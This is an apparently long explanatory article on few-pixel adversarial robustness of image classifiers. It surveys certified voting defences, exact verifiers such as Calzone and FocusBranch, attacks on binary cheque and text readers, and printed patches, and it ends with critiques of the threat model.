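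The certificate is then half the winner's lead, rounded down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, one vote is subtracted from the lead before halving. For example, if 60 networks vote "ship" and 33 vote "truck", the lead is 27 and the certificate is 13. After 13 votes change from "ship" to "truck", "ship" still wins by 47 to 46, but a fourteenth change could reverse the result. Since the method counts every vote, it needs no sampling or confidence level.

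For CIFAR-10, the best median came from 115 networks, each using only about nine of the 1,024 pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd spread each network's pixels evenly over the picture, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and the object is often near the centre. This raised the share of certified images by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with grouping pixels at random.

They also tested a run-off, which uses votes for losing classes. The first round picks the two most popular classes. In the second, every network votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, so a network that first chose "airplane" still helps decide between "ship" and "truck". To change the result, an attacker must either push the winner out of the top two or get another class into the second round and make it win there. The run-off raised the median certificate from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and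 from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

The guarantee also covers tampering with the training data, which randomized ablation's guarantee does not. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's example, an attacker who controls one sensor in a network can falsify its readings in every training example and in the input to be classified. Those readings reach only one of the voting models, so the attacker still controls only one vote. This guarantee is more relevant to the factory in the first section if the model learned from the same sensors.

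A certificate for scattered pixels also covers a solid patch of the same size, but it is weaker than it could be because it also allows for changes that a patch cannot make. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), Levine and Feizi designed a certificate for patches of known shape. Their method certified 57.7% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5 by 5 square, compared with 41.0% for feature partitioning. However, for 24-pixel rectangles, it certified between zero and 72.7% of images, depending on the rectangle's shape, while feature partitioning certified 41.6% against changes to any 24 pixels.

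### Certificates for regression

Feature partitioning also works for models that predict a number. The ensemble returns the median of the submodels' predictions rather than the mean, because a single extreme prediction can move a mean any distance. To move the median past a given limit, an attacker has to push more than half the predictions past it. Hammoudeh and Lowd used this fact in an earlier paper, *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022), to turn regression into a vote on whether the output is above or below the limit.

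Suppose 21 submodels predict a temperature, the true value is 15 °C, and the tolerance is 3 °C. Six submodels predict more than 18 °C and five predict less than 12 °C. The attacker needs five more predictions above 18 °C to push the median over that limit, or six more below 12 °C to push it under the lower one. The easier direction takes five changes, so the certificate is 4.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on two tabular datasets. The Weather data has 128 input features, such as date and latitude, and the tolerance was 3 °C. The Ames data has 352 features describing houses, and the tolerance was 15% of the true price.

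| Data and method | Median certificate | Predictions within tolerance before attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, feature partitioning | 4 | 76.1% |
| Weather, randomized ablation | 1 | 75.2% |
| Ames, feature partitioning | 3 | 65.5% |
| Ames, randomized ablation | 1 | 67.2% |

The ensembles used decision trees, which suit tabular data but do not work with ablation, so the ablation results come from linear models. Feature partitioning still did better than ablation when both used linear models.

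These certificates guarantee that the prediction stays close to the true value. The definition in the first section instead concerns how many inputs must change to move the prediction away from its original value. The same vote would certify a minimum for this number if one centred the tolerance on the original prediction.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies regression models by averaging their predictions over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. The certificate covers only changes of limited L2 size, so it gives no direct guarantee against an attacker who can set a few inputs to any value.

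### The largest certificates so far

The largest median for MNIST appears to come from Box-NN, a classifier that does not vote. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) introduced it in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*. Box-NN learns a set of boxes for each class, and each box gives a permitted range of brightness for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the image gets the label of the nearest box.

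If a digit has 10 pixels outside the nearest box for 3 and 38 outside the nearest box for any other class, the gap is 28. Altering one pixel raises the first count by at most one and lowers the second by at most one, so each altered pixel shrinks the gap by at most two, and 13 cannot close it. As with feature partitioning, the proof needs no sampling.

The table compares the best medians. Brackets show accuracy before any attack, where Levine and Feizi or Hammoudeh and Lowd report it for that setting.

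| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized ablation, majority rule | 8 (96.7%) | 7 (78.3%) |
| Randomized ablation, lead over the runner-up | 10 (93.1%) | 10 (64.7%) |
| Feature partitioning with run-off | 12 (87.2%) | 13 (62.4%) |
| Box-NN | 13 | |

Box-NN also reached a median of 22 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, compared with 16 for randomized ablation. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes are hard to learn for more complicated images, and they give no result for CIFAR-10. The figure of 13 for CIFAR-10, from 2023, still appears to be the highest.

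*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the count to models that take both an image and text as input. Its certificates cover attackers who may change a limited number of text tokens (words or parts of words) and also alter the image by a limited L2 distance. When the attacker could change even one token, the share of certified examples fell much faster as the permitted image change grew.

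### The price of a guarantee

Certificates can settle some comparisons between classifiers. Feature partitioning's median of 13 on CIFAR-10 means that at least half the test images need 14 or more altered pixels. For the L2-trained network in the GRS evaluation, 10 altered pixels are enough to defeat it on at least half. No future attack can reverse this ranking, because attacks can only lower the second figure. The comparison with sTRADES, the network trained on few-pixel attacks, remains open because its median is at most 18 but nobody has proved a lower bound.

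Accuracy falls considerably on anything harder than digits. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 labels 93.0% of images correctly, the voting classifier with a median certificate of 7 labels 78.3% correctly, and the ensemble with a median of 13 labels 62.4% correctly. On ImageNet, accuracy falls from about 76% to 61%. A user who rarely faces attacks would get many more misclassified images in exchange for the guarantee.

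Part of this loss is unavoidable with randomized ablation. To certify 50 altered pixels on a CIFAR-10 image, each copy could keep at most 13 pixels, and nearly all the copies would have to receive the same label. Few photographs are recognisable from 13 pixels. Certifying much larger numbers of altered pixels would need a different kind of argument.

Computation is less of an obstacle than it was. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests on a desktop computer, randomized ablation with 100,000 copies took 5.4 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image, while 115 small networks took about 7 milliseconds. Training the small networks took about ten times as long as training the single network for ablation, although they can be trained in parallel.

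All of these guarantees depend on the vote. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, explains that for methods that add random noise, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which combines the network's answers to many altered copies of an image. If the base classifier labels a whole image by itself, the guarantee no longer applies, and changing a single pixel might flip the label. Someone who already uses an ordinary network therefore learns nothing about its minimum count from these certificates. Guaranteeing a minimum for that network requires a proof about the unmodified network, such as those from the few-pixel verifier that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) speed up in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*.

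## Checking every small set of pixels in a fixed network

To prove that no change of up to four pixels can flip an ordinary network's label, a verifier has to rule out every set of four pixels and every combination of values those pixels could take. The 784 pixels of an MNIST digit form 15.6 billion sets of four, 2.4 trillion sets of five and 316 trillion sets of six. At a thousand sets a second, checking the sets of four alone would take about six months for one image.

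In 2023, Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen of the Technion in Israel presented Calzone, a verifier that avoids checking the sets one by one and often finishes within minutes on small networks. Given enough time, Calzone either proves that changing up to a given number of pixels cannot flip the label or finds a change that does. Running it for one pixel, then two, and so on until it finds such a change would give the exact minimum. Its proofs apply to the original network, unlike the certificates for voting classifiers.

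### Clearing many sets at once

If no change to a particular set of 50 pixels can flip the label, then no change to any four of them can either, because an attacker who can change all 50 could leave the other 46 alone. One proof about the 50 pixels therefore rules out a flip for all 230,300 sets of four within them.

To attempt such a proof, the verifier lets each pixel in the set take any valid value and keeps the rest of the image fixed. It then calculates bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. To keep the calculation manageable, it approximates each ReLU with two straight lines, one below it and one above. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is above zero, changing the pixels in the set cannot flip the output. A lower bound below zero is inconclusive, because the approximation error builds up from layer to layer.

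The four-pixel network from the first section shows how checking larger sets can reduce the number of checks. Its pixels a, b, c and d are all black, and its margin is 1 − 2·relu(a + b − 1) − 0.4c − 0.3d. If only b, c and d may change, a + b − 1 never rises above zero, so the margin cannot fall below 1 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3. Changing any or all of these three pixels therefore cannot flip the label. The same calculation rules out a, c and d. Only the pair a and b remains, and whitening both flips the label. These three checks establish that the minimum is exactly 2 pixels, while checking each pixel alone and then every pair could take ten.

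### A covering by hand

A covering design is a collection of larger sets chosen so that every small set lies inside at least one of them. Suppose an image has seven pixels and the attacker may change two. There are 21 pairs, but these seven triples contain them all:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}.

Pixels 2 and 7 appear together in {2, 5, 7}, for example, and pixels 3 and 6 in {3, 5, 6}. Each pair appears in exactly one triple, so no smaller collection of triples could cover every pair. If the verifier proves for each of the seven triples that changing its pixels cannot flip the label, then no change of two pixels can flip it.

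The saving is much greater on real images. An MNIST digit has 15.6 billion sets of four pixels, and each set of 50 pixels contains 230,300 of them. Covering them all therefore takes at least about 68,000 sets of 50 pixels, or about 4,000 sets of 100. Actual coverings need more because their sets overlap.

However, larger sets are harder to clear because more pixels may change at once. Calzone therefore starts by testing random sets of various sizes on the image. It records how often it clears sets of each size and how long that takes, then uses the results to choose the sizes that should minimize the total time.

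### When a larger set does not clear

If Calzone cannot clear a set, it covers that set with smaller ones and tries again. Suppose it clears every triple in the example except {2, 4, 6}. It then tries the pairs {2, 4}, {2, 6} and {4, 6}. If it cannot clear {4, 6}, it cannot split that pair further, because the attacker may change both pixels.

Calzone passes this pair to an exact mixed-integer linear programming solver. The solver represents the network as linear equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU outputs zero or passes its input on. It either finds values for pixels 4 and 6 that flip the label or proves that none exist. In this example, the whole proof takes seven triples, three pairs and one call to the solver.

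The solver is exact but slow. In Calzone's tests, it failed to scale even to three changed pixels when applied to the whole problem without coverings.

### Sets of different sizes

Calzone's first covering uses sets of equal size. Some of the coverings with the fewest sets come from finite geometries. The seven triples above, for example, form the Fano plane, the smallest projective plane. Finite geometries exist only for particular numbers of points. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, a successor to Calzone that starts from a geometry with more points than the image has pixels and deletes the extra points.

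Deleting pixel 7 from the example leaves four triples and the pairs {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {3, 4}. These sets still contain all 15 pairs of the remaining six pixels, but they differ in size. This complicates the planning, because a covering with a few very large sets may cause many failures.

CoVerD can choose among many candidate coverings without building them, because formulas give the average size of their sets and how much the sizes vary. In the example, each of the six remaining pixels belongs to three of the seven sets, so the set sizes add up to 18 and average 18/7, or about 2.6, whichever pixel is deleted. CoVerD then generates the chosen covering's sets as needed, which saves memory and lets several processors share the work.

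CoVerD was on average 2.8 to 5.1 times as fast as Calzone, depending on the group of tests. It also completed 73% of new cases with budgets of five and six pixels within five hours per image. Some of the six-pixel proofs took no more than 42 minutes.

### Counting only the largest effects

Calzone and the original CoVerD do more work than necessary because, when they test a set of 50 pixels, they allow all 50 to change, although the attacker may change only four. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen removed this excess by computing bounds that count only as many pixels as the attacker may change. For a linear function, this calculation is the sorting method from the first section.

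In one example, a neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ from three inputs that may range from −1 to 1. The inputs are −0.3, 0 and 0.65, so the neuron's value is 3.95. Changing the inputs can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. If all three may change, the lower bound is −12. If only two may change, it rises to 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. Small improvements like this add up over the network, raising the lower bound on the final output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output stays positive.

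With these bounds, CoVerD ran 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on the hardest cases where the label was robust. Coverings are still necessary. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied the bounds to whole images without a covering, they could not prove any image robust to even one changed pixel on four of eight networks.

### Fixing one altered pixel at a time

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added another way to divide the problem. With a budget of five, its verifier can assume that one particular pixel has changed and let the other four changes fall anywhere else in the image. The bound then adds the effect of the chosen pixel to the four largest effects elsewhere. Most pixels have little effect, so this total is usually lower than the sum of the five largest effects, which makes the proof easier.

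If the proof succeeds, no change to any set of five pixels that includes the chosen pixel can flip the output. An MNIST digit has about 15.5 billion such sets. If the proof fails, the verifier also chooses a second pixel to alter, then a third, and so on. It skips any pair that includes a pixel it has already ruled out. For each image, it tests a sample of cases to decide whether to start this way or with a covering.

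Deng and colleagues compared the verifiers on 740 image-network pairs for which nobody had found a successful attack that changed five pixels or fewer. Each verifier had 30 minutes per pair on a machine with four graphics processors. FocusBranch proved robustness for 641 pairs, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the tighter bounds and 100 for the original CoVerD.

Part of this lead comes from checking many sets in parallel, which the other verifiers do less efficiently. Without parallel processing, in tests mostly at five and six pixels, FocusBranch still proved 292 cases on fully connected networks, compared with 197 for the improved CoVerD. But on convolutional networks it proved fewer, 140 compared with 155. Because convolutional filters are small, the bounds for these networks tend to depend heavily on a few pixels. Even a single change that may fall anywhere can hit one of those pixels,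 so the new division gains little.

FocusBranch rarely needs the exact solver. Of its 2,799 successful proofs across all budgets, only 206, or 7.4%, called it at all.

### Exact answers for small networks

The table shows eight networks that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen used. The neuron counts come from Deng and colleagues. The accuracy and one-pixel results are for the first 100 test images. The last column gives the largest budget tested with CoVerD, which had a limit of five hours per image on eight graphics processors.

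| Network | Neurons | Correct before attack | Withstand any one-pixel change | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, L-infinity-trained | 1,000 | 99 | 97 | 4 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 98 | 95 | 5 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, L-infinity-trained | 3,604 | 94 | 93 | 6 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, L-infinity-trained | 4,504 | 99 | 94 | 5 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 34,688 | 97 | 94 | 3 |
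| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, L-infinity-trained | 3,604 | 83 | 75 | 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, L-infinity-trained | 4,504 | 86 | 83 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, L-infinity-trained | 4,852 | 70 | 61 | 3 |

The one-pixel column gives true values, which an attack alone cannot provide. On the CIFAR-10 network, exactly nine of the 70 correctly labelled images (13%) have a count of 1.

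At higher budgets, attacks and proofs together can determine the robustness curve. Deng and colleagues first ran σ-zero to find images whose classification could be flipped by changing a few pixels, then tried to prove the rest robust. The table shows how many of 100 MNIST digits each of the two small convolutional networks labels correctly under every possible attack. A range means that some cases ran out of time.

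| Changed pixels | Without L-infinity training | With L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87 | 84 |
| 4 | 81 | 74 |
| 5 | 69–73 | 67 |
| 6 | 49–64 | 55–62 |

For the network without L-infinity training, at least 69 digits need six or more changed pixels, so the median is at least 6. CornerSearch's median of 7 was an upper bound for a different MNIST network, but the similarity of the two figures suggests that the best attacks on digits come fairly close to the true minimum.

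L-infinity training did not help against changes to three, four or five pixels. The differences between the networks are small enough that testing another 100 digits might reverse them, but a better attack on these digits could not. At six pixels the ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust.

Such results also depend on correct software. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, an established verification program, had declared some images robust even though other tools had found successful attacks within the budget. The program's mathematical method was sound, but they traced the error to code that assumes every input value lies between 0 and 1, which is not true of networks that rescale their inputs.

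### Bounds from a grid of values

Ruan, Wu and colleagues had earlier tried to bound the count from above and below in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018). Their method needs only the network's outputs. It tries a grid of values for every pixel, then every pair, then every triple, and records how far each change lowers the network's confidence in its label. If changing one pixel never flips the label, the count is at least 2, and if changing two never does, it is at least 3.

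The same trials also produce an upper bound. The method applies the most damaging changes one after another until the label flips. If no single pixel flips a digit's label but five accumulated changes do, the minimum is between 2 and 5, and Ruan and colleagues would report the midpoint, 3.5, with a possible error of 1.5. A user can stop at any time and keep the current range. Ruan and colleagues average these ranges over a set of test images to describe the whole network.

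A grid search tests only some pixel values, so it can miss a flip that occurs between them. To rule this out, Ruan and colleagues assume a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the network's output can change. If the grid is fine enough for that limit, the search cannot miss a flip between grid points. With a coarser grid, the lower bound is only an estimate.

The lower bound has another weakness. At each stage, the method checks the label only for the change that most lowers confidence in the original class, but with more than two classes, a different change may be the one that flips the label. For example, one change might lower "cat" to 40% and spread the other 60% evenly over nine classes, which leaves "cat" as the top class. Another might lower "cat" only to 45% but raise "dog" to 55%, which flips the label.

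The number of network runs also rises steeply with the number of pixels changed. With ten grid values per pixel, an MNIST digit requires 7,840 runs for single pixels, about 31 million for pairs and 80 billion for triples. Ruan and colleagues applied their tool to 15 networks, including five ImageNet classifiers, which exact verifiers have not handled. But they acknowledge that closing the range completely may be impractical for large networks.

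### What stops exact verification

FocusBranch proved 99.8% of its cases at three pixels and 98.8% at four, but 86.6% at five and 57% at six. Each extra pixel multiplies the number of pixel sets by more than 100 and loosens the bounds, because more of the image can change.

The bounds are also looser for larger networks, since the slack passes through more layers. On the network with 34,688 neurons, Deng and colleagues tested only ten images, allowing up to three changed pixels and setting a one-hour limit. They proved eight of the nine correctly labelled images robust, in an average of 13 minutes, and relied heavily on the exact solver. A standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the design used for sAT and sTRADES, has more than half a million neurons.

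Colour images are harder to check because each altered pixel has three values that can change. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues again tested ten images at three pixels. The network labelled nine correctly, and four of those were already known to flip. FocusBranch proved four of the remaining five robust and ran out of time on the other. Checking ImageNet is even less feasible because each image has about 21 trillion sets of three pixels, nearly nine times the number of sets of five in an MNIST digit.

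Highly robust networks are especially hard to verify because a proof has to rule out larger sets of pixels. Block attacks showed that the median number of pixels that must change for sTRADES is at most 18. If it is exactly 18, proving this for one image at the median would require ruling out about 4 × 10³⁶ sets of 17 pixels.

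## Bank cheques and printed stickers: does the count measure resistance to spoofing?

Requiring many pixel changes protects a classifier from spoofing only if changing more pixels takes the attacker more effort. The count seems to be a good measure of resistance for text-recognition software that works on pure black-and-white images, because a pixel can only be flipped and the number of flips is the whole distortion. It works poorly for printed stickers, since one sticker alters thousands of neighbouring pixels at once.

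### Images with only two values

Programs that read cheques, invoices or number plates typically convert the picture to black and white first, so every pixel is either 0 or 1. If an attacker flips 12 pixels, the L0 distance is 12, the sum of the absolute changes is also 12, and the L2 distance is the square root of 12. The L-infinity distance is 1, as it is for any altered image. Every flipped pixel changes by the same amount, so the objection that a pixel count treats faint and glaring changes alike does not apply here.

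*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) presented SCAR, a black-box attack on classifiers of binary images. A simple version of SCAR tries flipping each pixel in turn and keeps the flip that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches the limit on flipped pixels, which was one fifth of the average number of foreground pixels per character.

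Unlike the plain version, SCAR flips only pixels on the border between black and white areas, where a change looks like a slightly rough edge rather than a stray speck. It also saves queries by first trying the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and the pixels that had a large effect in the previous round. Neither version ever undoes a change, and the saliency map attack doesn't either.

Balkanski and colleagues tested attacks on a convolutional network with 99.0% accuracy, using 100 black-and-white MNIST digits. The plain version of the SCAR attack changed the network's label for 80% of the digits by flipping at most 7 of the 784 pixels. SCAR itself needed slightly more flips, but both versions succeeded on nearly every digit. The pointwise attack succeeded on about 85%, and a method that tries pixels in random order succeeded on about 40%.

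Restricting the attacker to two colours does not seem to make a digit's classification much harder to flip. CornerSearch needed a median of 7 pixels on greyscale digits, although it attacked a different network.

SCAR's design is evidence against using the pixel count to measure effort. Balkanski and colleagues accepted a higher count in exchange for fewer queries and a less visible result, because someone editing an image file can flip 20 pixels as easily as 10.

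### One pixel in a printed word

Tesseract is a popular open-source program that reads printed text. Balkanski and colleagues attacked it by altering images of 100 four-letter English words that it had read correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if Tesseract read a different dictionary word, so turning "one" into "oe" would not count. Even under this rule, flipping a single pixel was enough for around half the words.

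SCAR changed 76 of the 100 words within its budget. "Race" became "rate", "hail" became "fail" and "show" became "how". "Idle" took five pixel flips to become "die", and flipping any one of most of its pixels raised Tesseract's confidence in the correct reading. A random speck of dirt would therefore be much less likely than a chosen pixel to change that word.

The dictionary rule makes these counts higher than ordinary untargeted counts, which accept any wrong output. Most misspellings of a word are not words, whereas any wrong label for a digit is still a valid digit. Balkanski and colleagues suggest that SCAR failed on some words because the nearest other word was several letters away.

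### Reading the amount twice

A cheque gives its amount in digits and again in words. Cheque-processing software reads the two with separate classifiers and flags the cheque if they disagree or if either has low confidence. An attacker must therefore make both classifiers return the same wrong amount.

This can raise the count by more than one might expect. Suppose that a cheque is for $401 and that these are the fewest flips that produce each of three wrong amounts:

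| Wrong amount | Flips in the digits | Flips in the words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $407 | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| $481 | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| $701 | 12 | 15 | 27 |

The easiest error in the digits takes 4 flips and the easiest in the words takes 6, or 10 altogether. But these errors produce two different amounts, so the software would flag the cheque. Producing the same error in both places takes at least 27 flips.

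Balkanski and colleagues licensed software from companies that supply most of the major US banks and attacked it with 111 cheques. They succeeded on 19 (17.1%). In about three-quarters of the successes, both classifiers gave the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50%. Those cheques needed an average of 11.77 pixel flips in the digits and 14.85 in the words, about 27 in total, in images around 1,000 pixels wide.

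The second reading probably explains much of the gap between 17.1% and the near-total success on single digits, but the experiment did not test this by attacking the same software with one reading switched off. Some of the other 92 cheques might also be vulnerable to a better search, because the software reports probabilities for only a few likely amounts, which makes it hard to find a wrong amount that works for both classifiers. The average of 27 flips excludes the cheques on which the attack failed, and these may need more flips.

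The number of queries is a better measure of the work involved. Successful attacks averaged 1,615 queries for the digits and 8,757 for the words, and each query cost money. The words required more than five times as many queries but only about 26% more flips. A bank that limited repeated submissions would make the attack harder without changing any cheque's count.

### How high a count can go

Low counts are not inevitable for black-and-white images. Balkanski and colleagues prove that, for images with d pixels and m classes, there is a linear classifier for which every class contains at least one image that keeps its label after any

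d/4 − ½√(2d ln m)

flips. The first term grows in proportion to the size of the image, and the second grows only with its square root. With 784 pixels and ten classes, the formula gives 196 − 30, or about 166, so no set of 165 flips can change the label of such an image.

In the proof, black pixels are −1, white pixels are +1, and each class has a random black-and-white template. A class's score is the number of pixels that match its template minus the number that do not. If an image is identical to one class's template, that class scores 784, and any other class scores close to zero because its template matches about half the pixels. Some random templates will resemble each other more closely, but the proof shows that a set of ten exists in which no other class scores more than about 120.

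Each flip lowers the correct class's score by 2 and raises a rival's by at most 2, so it narrows the gap by at most 4. The gap is at least about 664, so closing it takes at least about 166 flips.

This guarantee covers only the most robust image in each class. A second theorem covers typical images, using a classifier that separates mostly black images from mostly white ones. With this classifier, a random image of d pixels needs at least √d/8 pixel flips on average. That is 3.5 flips for 784 pixels, and as d grows, √d/8 becomes a smaller share of the image.

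The theorems rule out an attack that works on every image and every classifier with only a few pixel flips. They do not show that a useful text-recognition system can have such high flip counts, because the proofs use templates that look like random noise and classifiers that cannot recognize text.

### Thousands of pixels in one sticker

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a printed sticker that makes a classifier report a chosen object. In the demonstration, a VGG16 network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put the sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

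To make one patch work in many scenes, Brown and colleagues optimised its pattern over many training images. They inserted it at random positions, sizes and angles, and maximised the average log-probability of "toaster". They tested it digitally on five ImageNet networks, with 400 images for each patch size. The patch worked far better than an ordinary picture of a toaster, although both replaced part of the image. A printed version also had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

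Patches are large compared with few-pixel attacks. *LaVAN* (2018) describes patches that cover up to 2% of an image, avoid the main object and still fool the Inception v3 network with very high success rates. For that network's input of 299 by 299 pixels, *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) gives a patch of 42 by 42 pixels (1,764 in total) as about 2% of the image and one of 95 by 95 (9,025 in total) as about 10%. GRS reduced a standard ImageNet network's robust accuracy to 3.3% by changing only 50 scattered pixels. Patches are usually designed for a harder task, which is to produce a chosen label in many images. Their designers also have little reason to use fewer pixels, since a printer can fill a whole square as easily as a few dots.

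A patch's position can matter more than its size. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) digitally inserted a small patch of 1,024 pixels or a large one of 4,096 into ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. They placed each patch at random, in the centre, or where a separate network's activations marked the image as most important for the target class. The table shows how often the classifier returned the target class.

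| Classifier and patch | Random position | Centre | Chosen position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, small | 5.0% | 4.8% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50, large | 8.7% | 50.5% | 100.0% |
| DenseNet-121, small | 29.5% | 91.5% | 99.7% |
| DenseNet-121, large | 14.6% | 79.7% | 99.6% |
| ViT-B/16, small | 2.7% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| ViT-B/16, large | 87.9% | 79.9% | 100.0% |

On ResNet-50, quadrupling the number of pixels in a randomly placed patch raised the success rate by less than four percentage points, while moving the small patch to the chosen position raised it by more than 90 points. On DenseNet-121, the large patch did worse than the small one at both the random and the central positions.

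### What a camera does to a chosen pixel

An attacker can set one pixel exactly by editing the image file but not by changing the scene, because the camera computes each pixel from the light that reaches it, and software may then crop and resize the picture. Suppose a printed dot would brighten exactly one pixel by 100 levels. If the camera moves half a pixel sideways and half a pixel down, the same light falls on four pixels and brightens each by about 25. Even without this spreading, about two-thirds of successful one-pixel attacks failed when Vargas and Su moved the change to a neighbouring pixel.

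In *CAAP*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied patches that people could wear on their palms to mislead palmprint scanners. The patches must work despite changes caused by printing, hand position, distance, lighting and sensor noise. With a fixed limit on the number of pixels, they chose a cross over a compact block because its arms reach more of the lines the scanner relies on.

The number of pixels a sticker covers also depends on the camera's distance. A sticker 64 pixels wide at three metres is about 32 pixels wide at six, so it covers a quarter as many pixels, although the attacker has done the same work. Distance does weaken real patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports tests with a printed patch and 540 phone images. The detector's average precision, a combined measure of how reliably it finds objects, rose from 60% at close range to 85%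 at nine metres. Stronger light also made the patch less effective.

Physical attacks can still work very well. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that sign-recognition systems classify as road signs. The printed pictures succeeded 83.3% of the time on average across distances, angles, lighting conditions and signs. They succeeded 97% of the time on the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands. An older method that optimised individual pixel values was about a fifth as successful overall, which Ma and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting to the model used to design the attack.

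*The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a success rate close to 80% for printed patches along the edges of traffic signs, tested against the model used to design them. An attack that works on one system may fail on another. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that published attacks worked every time against some functions of commercial cars but much less often overall. One likely reason is that many commercial systems have a spatial memory for signs, so the car's behaviour does not depend on each frame alone. This memory can make an attack harder even if the number of pixels that must change in each frame stays the same.

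Ma and colleagues' attack uses a picture made from scratch instead of an altered sign, so there is also no obvious original from which to count changed pixels. One could compare the scene with and without the picture, but the count would again depend on the car's distance from it.

### Counting stickers instead of pixels

If flipping a classifier's output required changing enough pixels, patches would fail too. But the best median certificate for ImageNet in Levine and Feizi's tests was 16 pixels, about 1% of the 1,764 pixels in a 42 by 42 patch.

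Resistance to scattered pixels in tests doesn't reliably predict resistance to spoofing either. Zhong and Liu trained their sAT network on few-pixel changes to images from 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked it with several kinds of change that cover about the same number of pixels.

| Permitted change | Pixels | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 200 | 61.2% |
| One row | 224 | 65.8% |
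| One 14 by 14 patch | 196 | 14.6% |

An older patch attack lowered the last figure to 10.2%. Like the earlier result for two blocks, the patch result shows that the 61.2% figure mainly reflects a weak search. Anyone who relied on it would badly overestimate the network's resistance to a small sticker.

Counting altered groups of pixels, as Balda and colleagues do, suits stickers better. Zhong and Liu use groups such as rows or squares. A 14 by 14 sticker then counts as one change instead of 196. If each sticker takes about the same effort, the smallest number of stickers that flips the label measures the attacker's effort much better than the number of pixels does.

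### Attackers who ignore the rules

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that research on small perturbations seldom describes a real attacker. In the usual setup, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

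Their examples show how much freedom attackers usually have. Somebody who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. A driver avoiding traffic cameras would prefer to obscure the number plate so that a human reviewer can't read it either. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers accept a visibly altered picture.

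Much of this criticism concerns invisible changes, whereas the pixel count allows very visible ones. But using the count to measure resistance to spoofing still assumes that the attacker starts from a given image and benefits from changing as few pixels as possible. Gilmer and colleagues reject the same assumption for malicious software. Some defences limit how many features of a program an attacker may alter, but real malware writers can change as much of the program as they like, provided it still works.

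An attacker who can choose the starting image may not need to change any pixels. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. A misclassified image has a count of 0, and a defence that raises the median count can also make misclassified images more common, as Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble did on CIFAR-10.

Changing more pixels can also make an attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across MNIST digits and submitted the altered images to a network trained against L-infinity attacks. They needed no knowledge of the network, which made an error after a median of 6 queries. A line can cover many more pixels than the seven or so that the best few-pixel attacks need, but finding those seven takes much more searching.

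Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that fraudsters would bother with adversarial cheques. Ordinary cheque forgery already exists, and a bank would reverse the payment sooner if a teller saw that the image did not match the amount paid. Two years later, Balkanski and colleagues proved that the software could be fooled, but did not answer this objection. A person looking at their altered $401 cheque would still read $401. The 17.1% success rate therefore measures a weakness in the software and is little evidence of how often such a fraud would make money.

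### Broken pixels and tampered hardware

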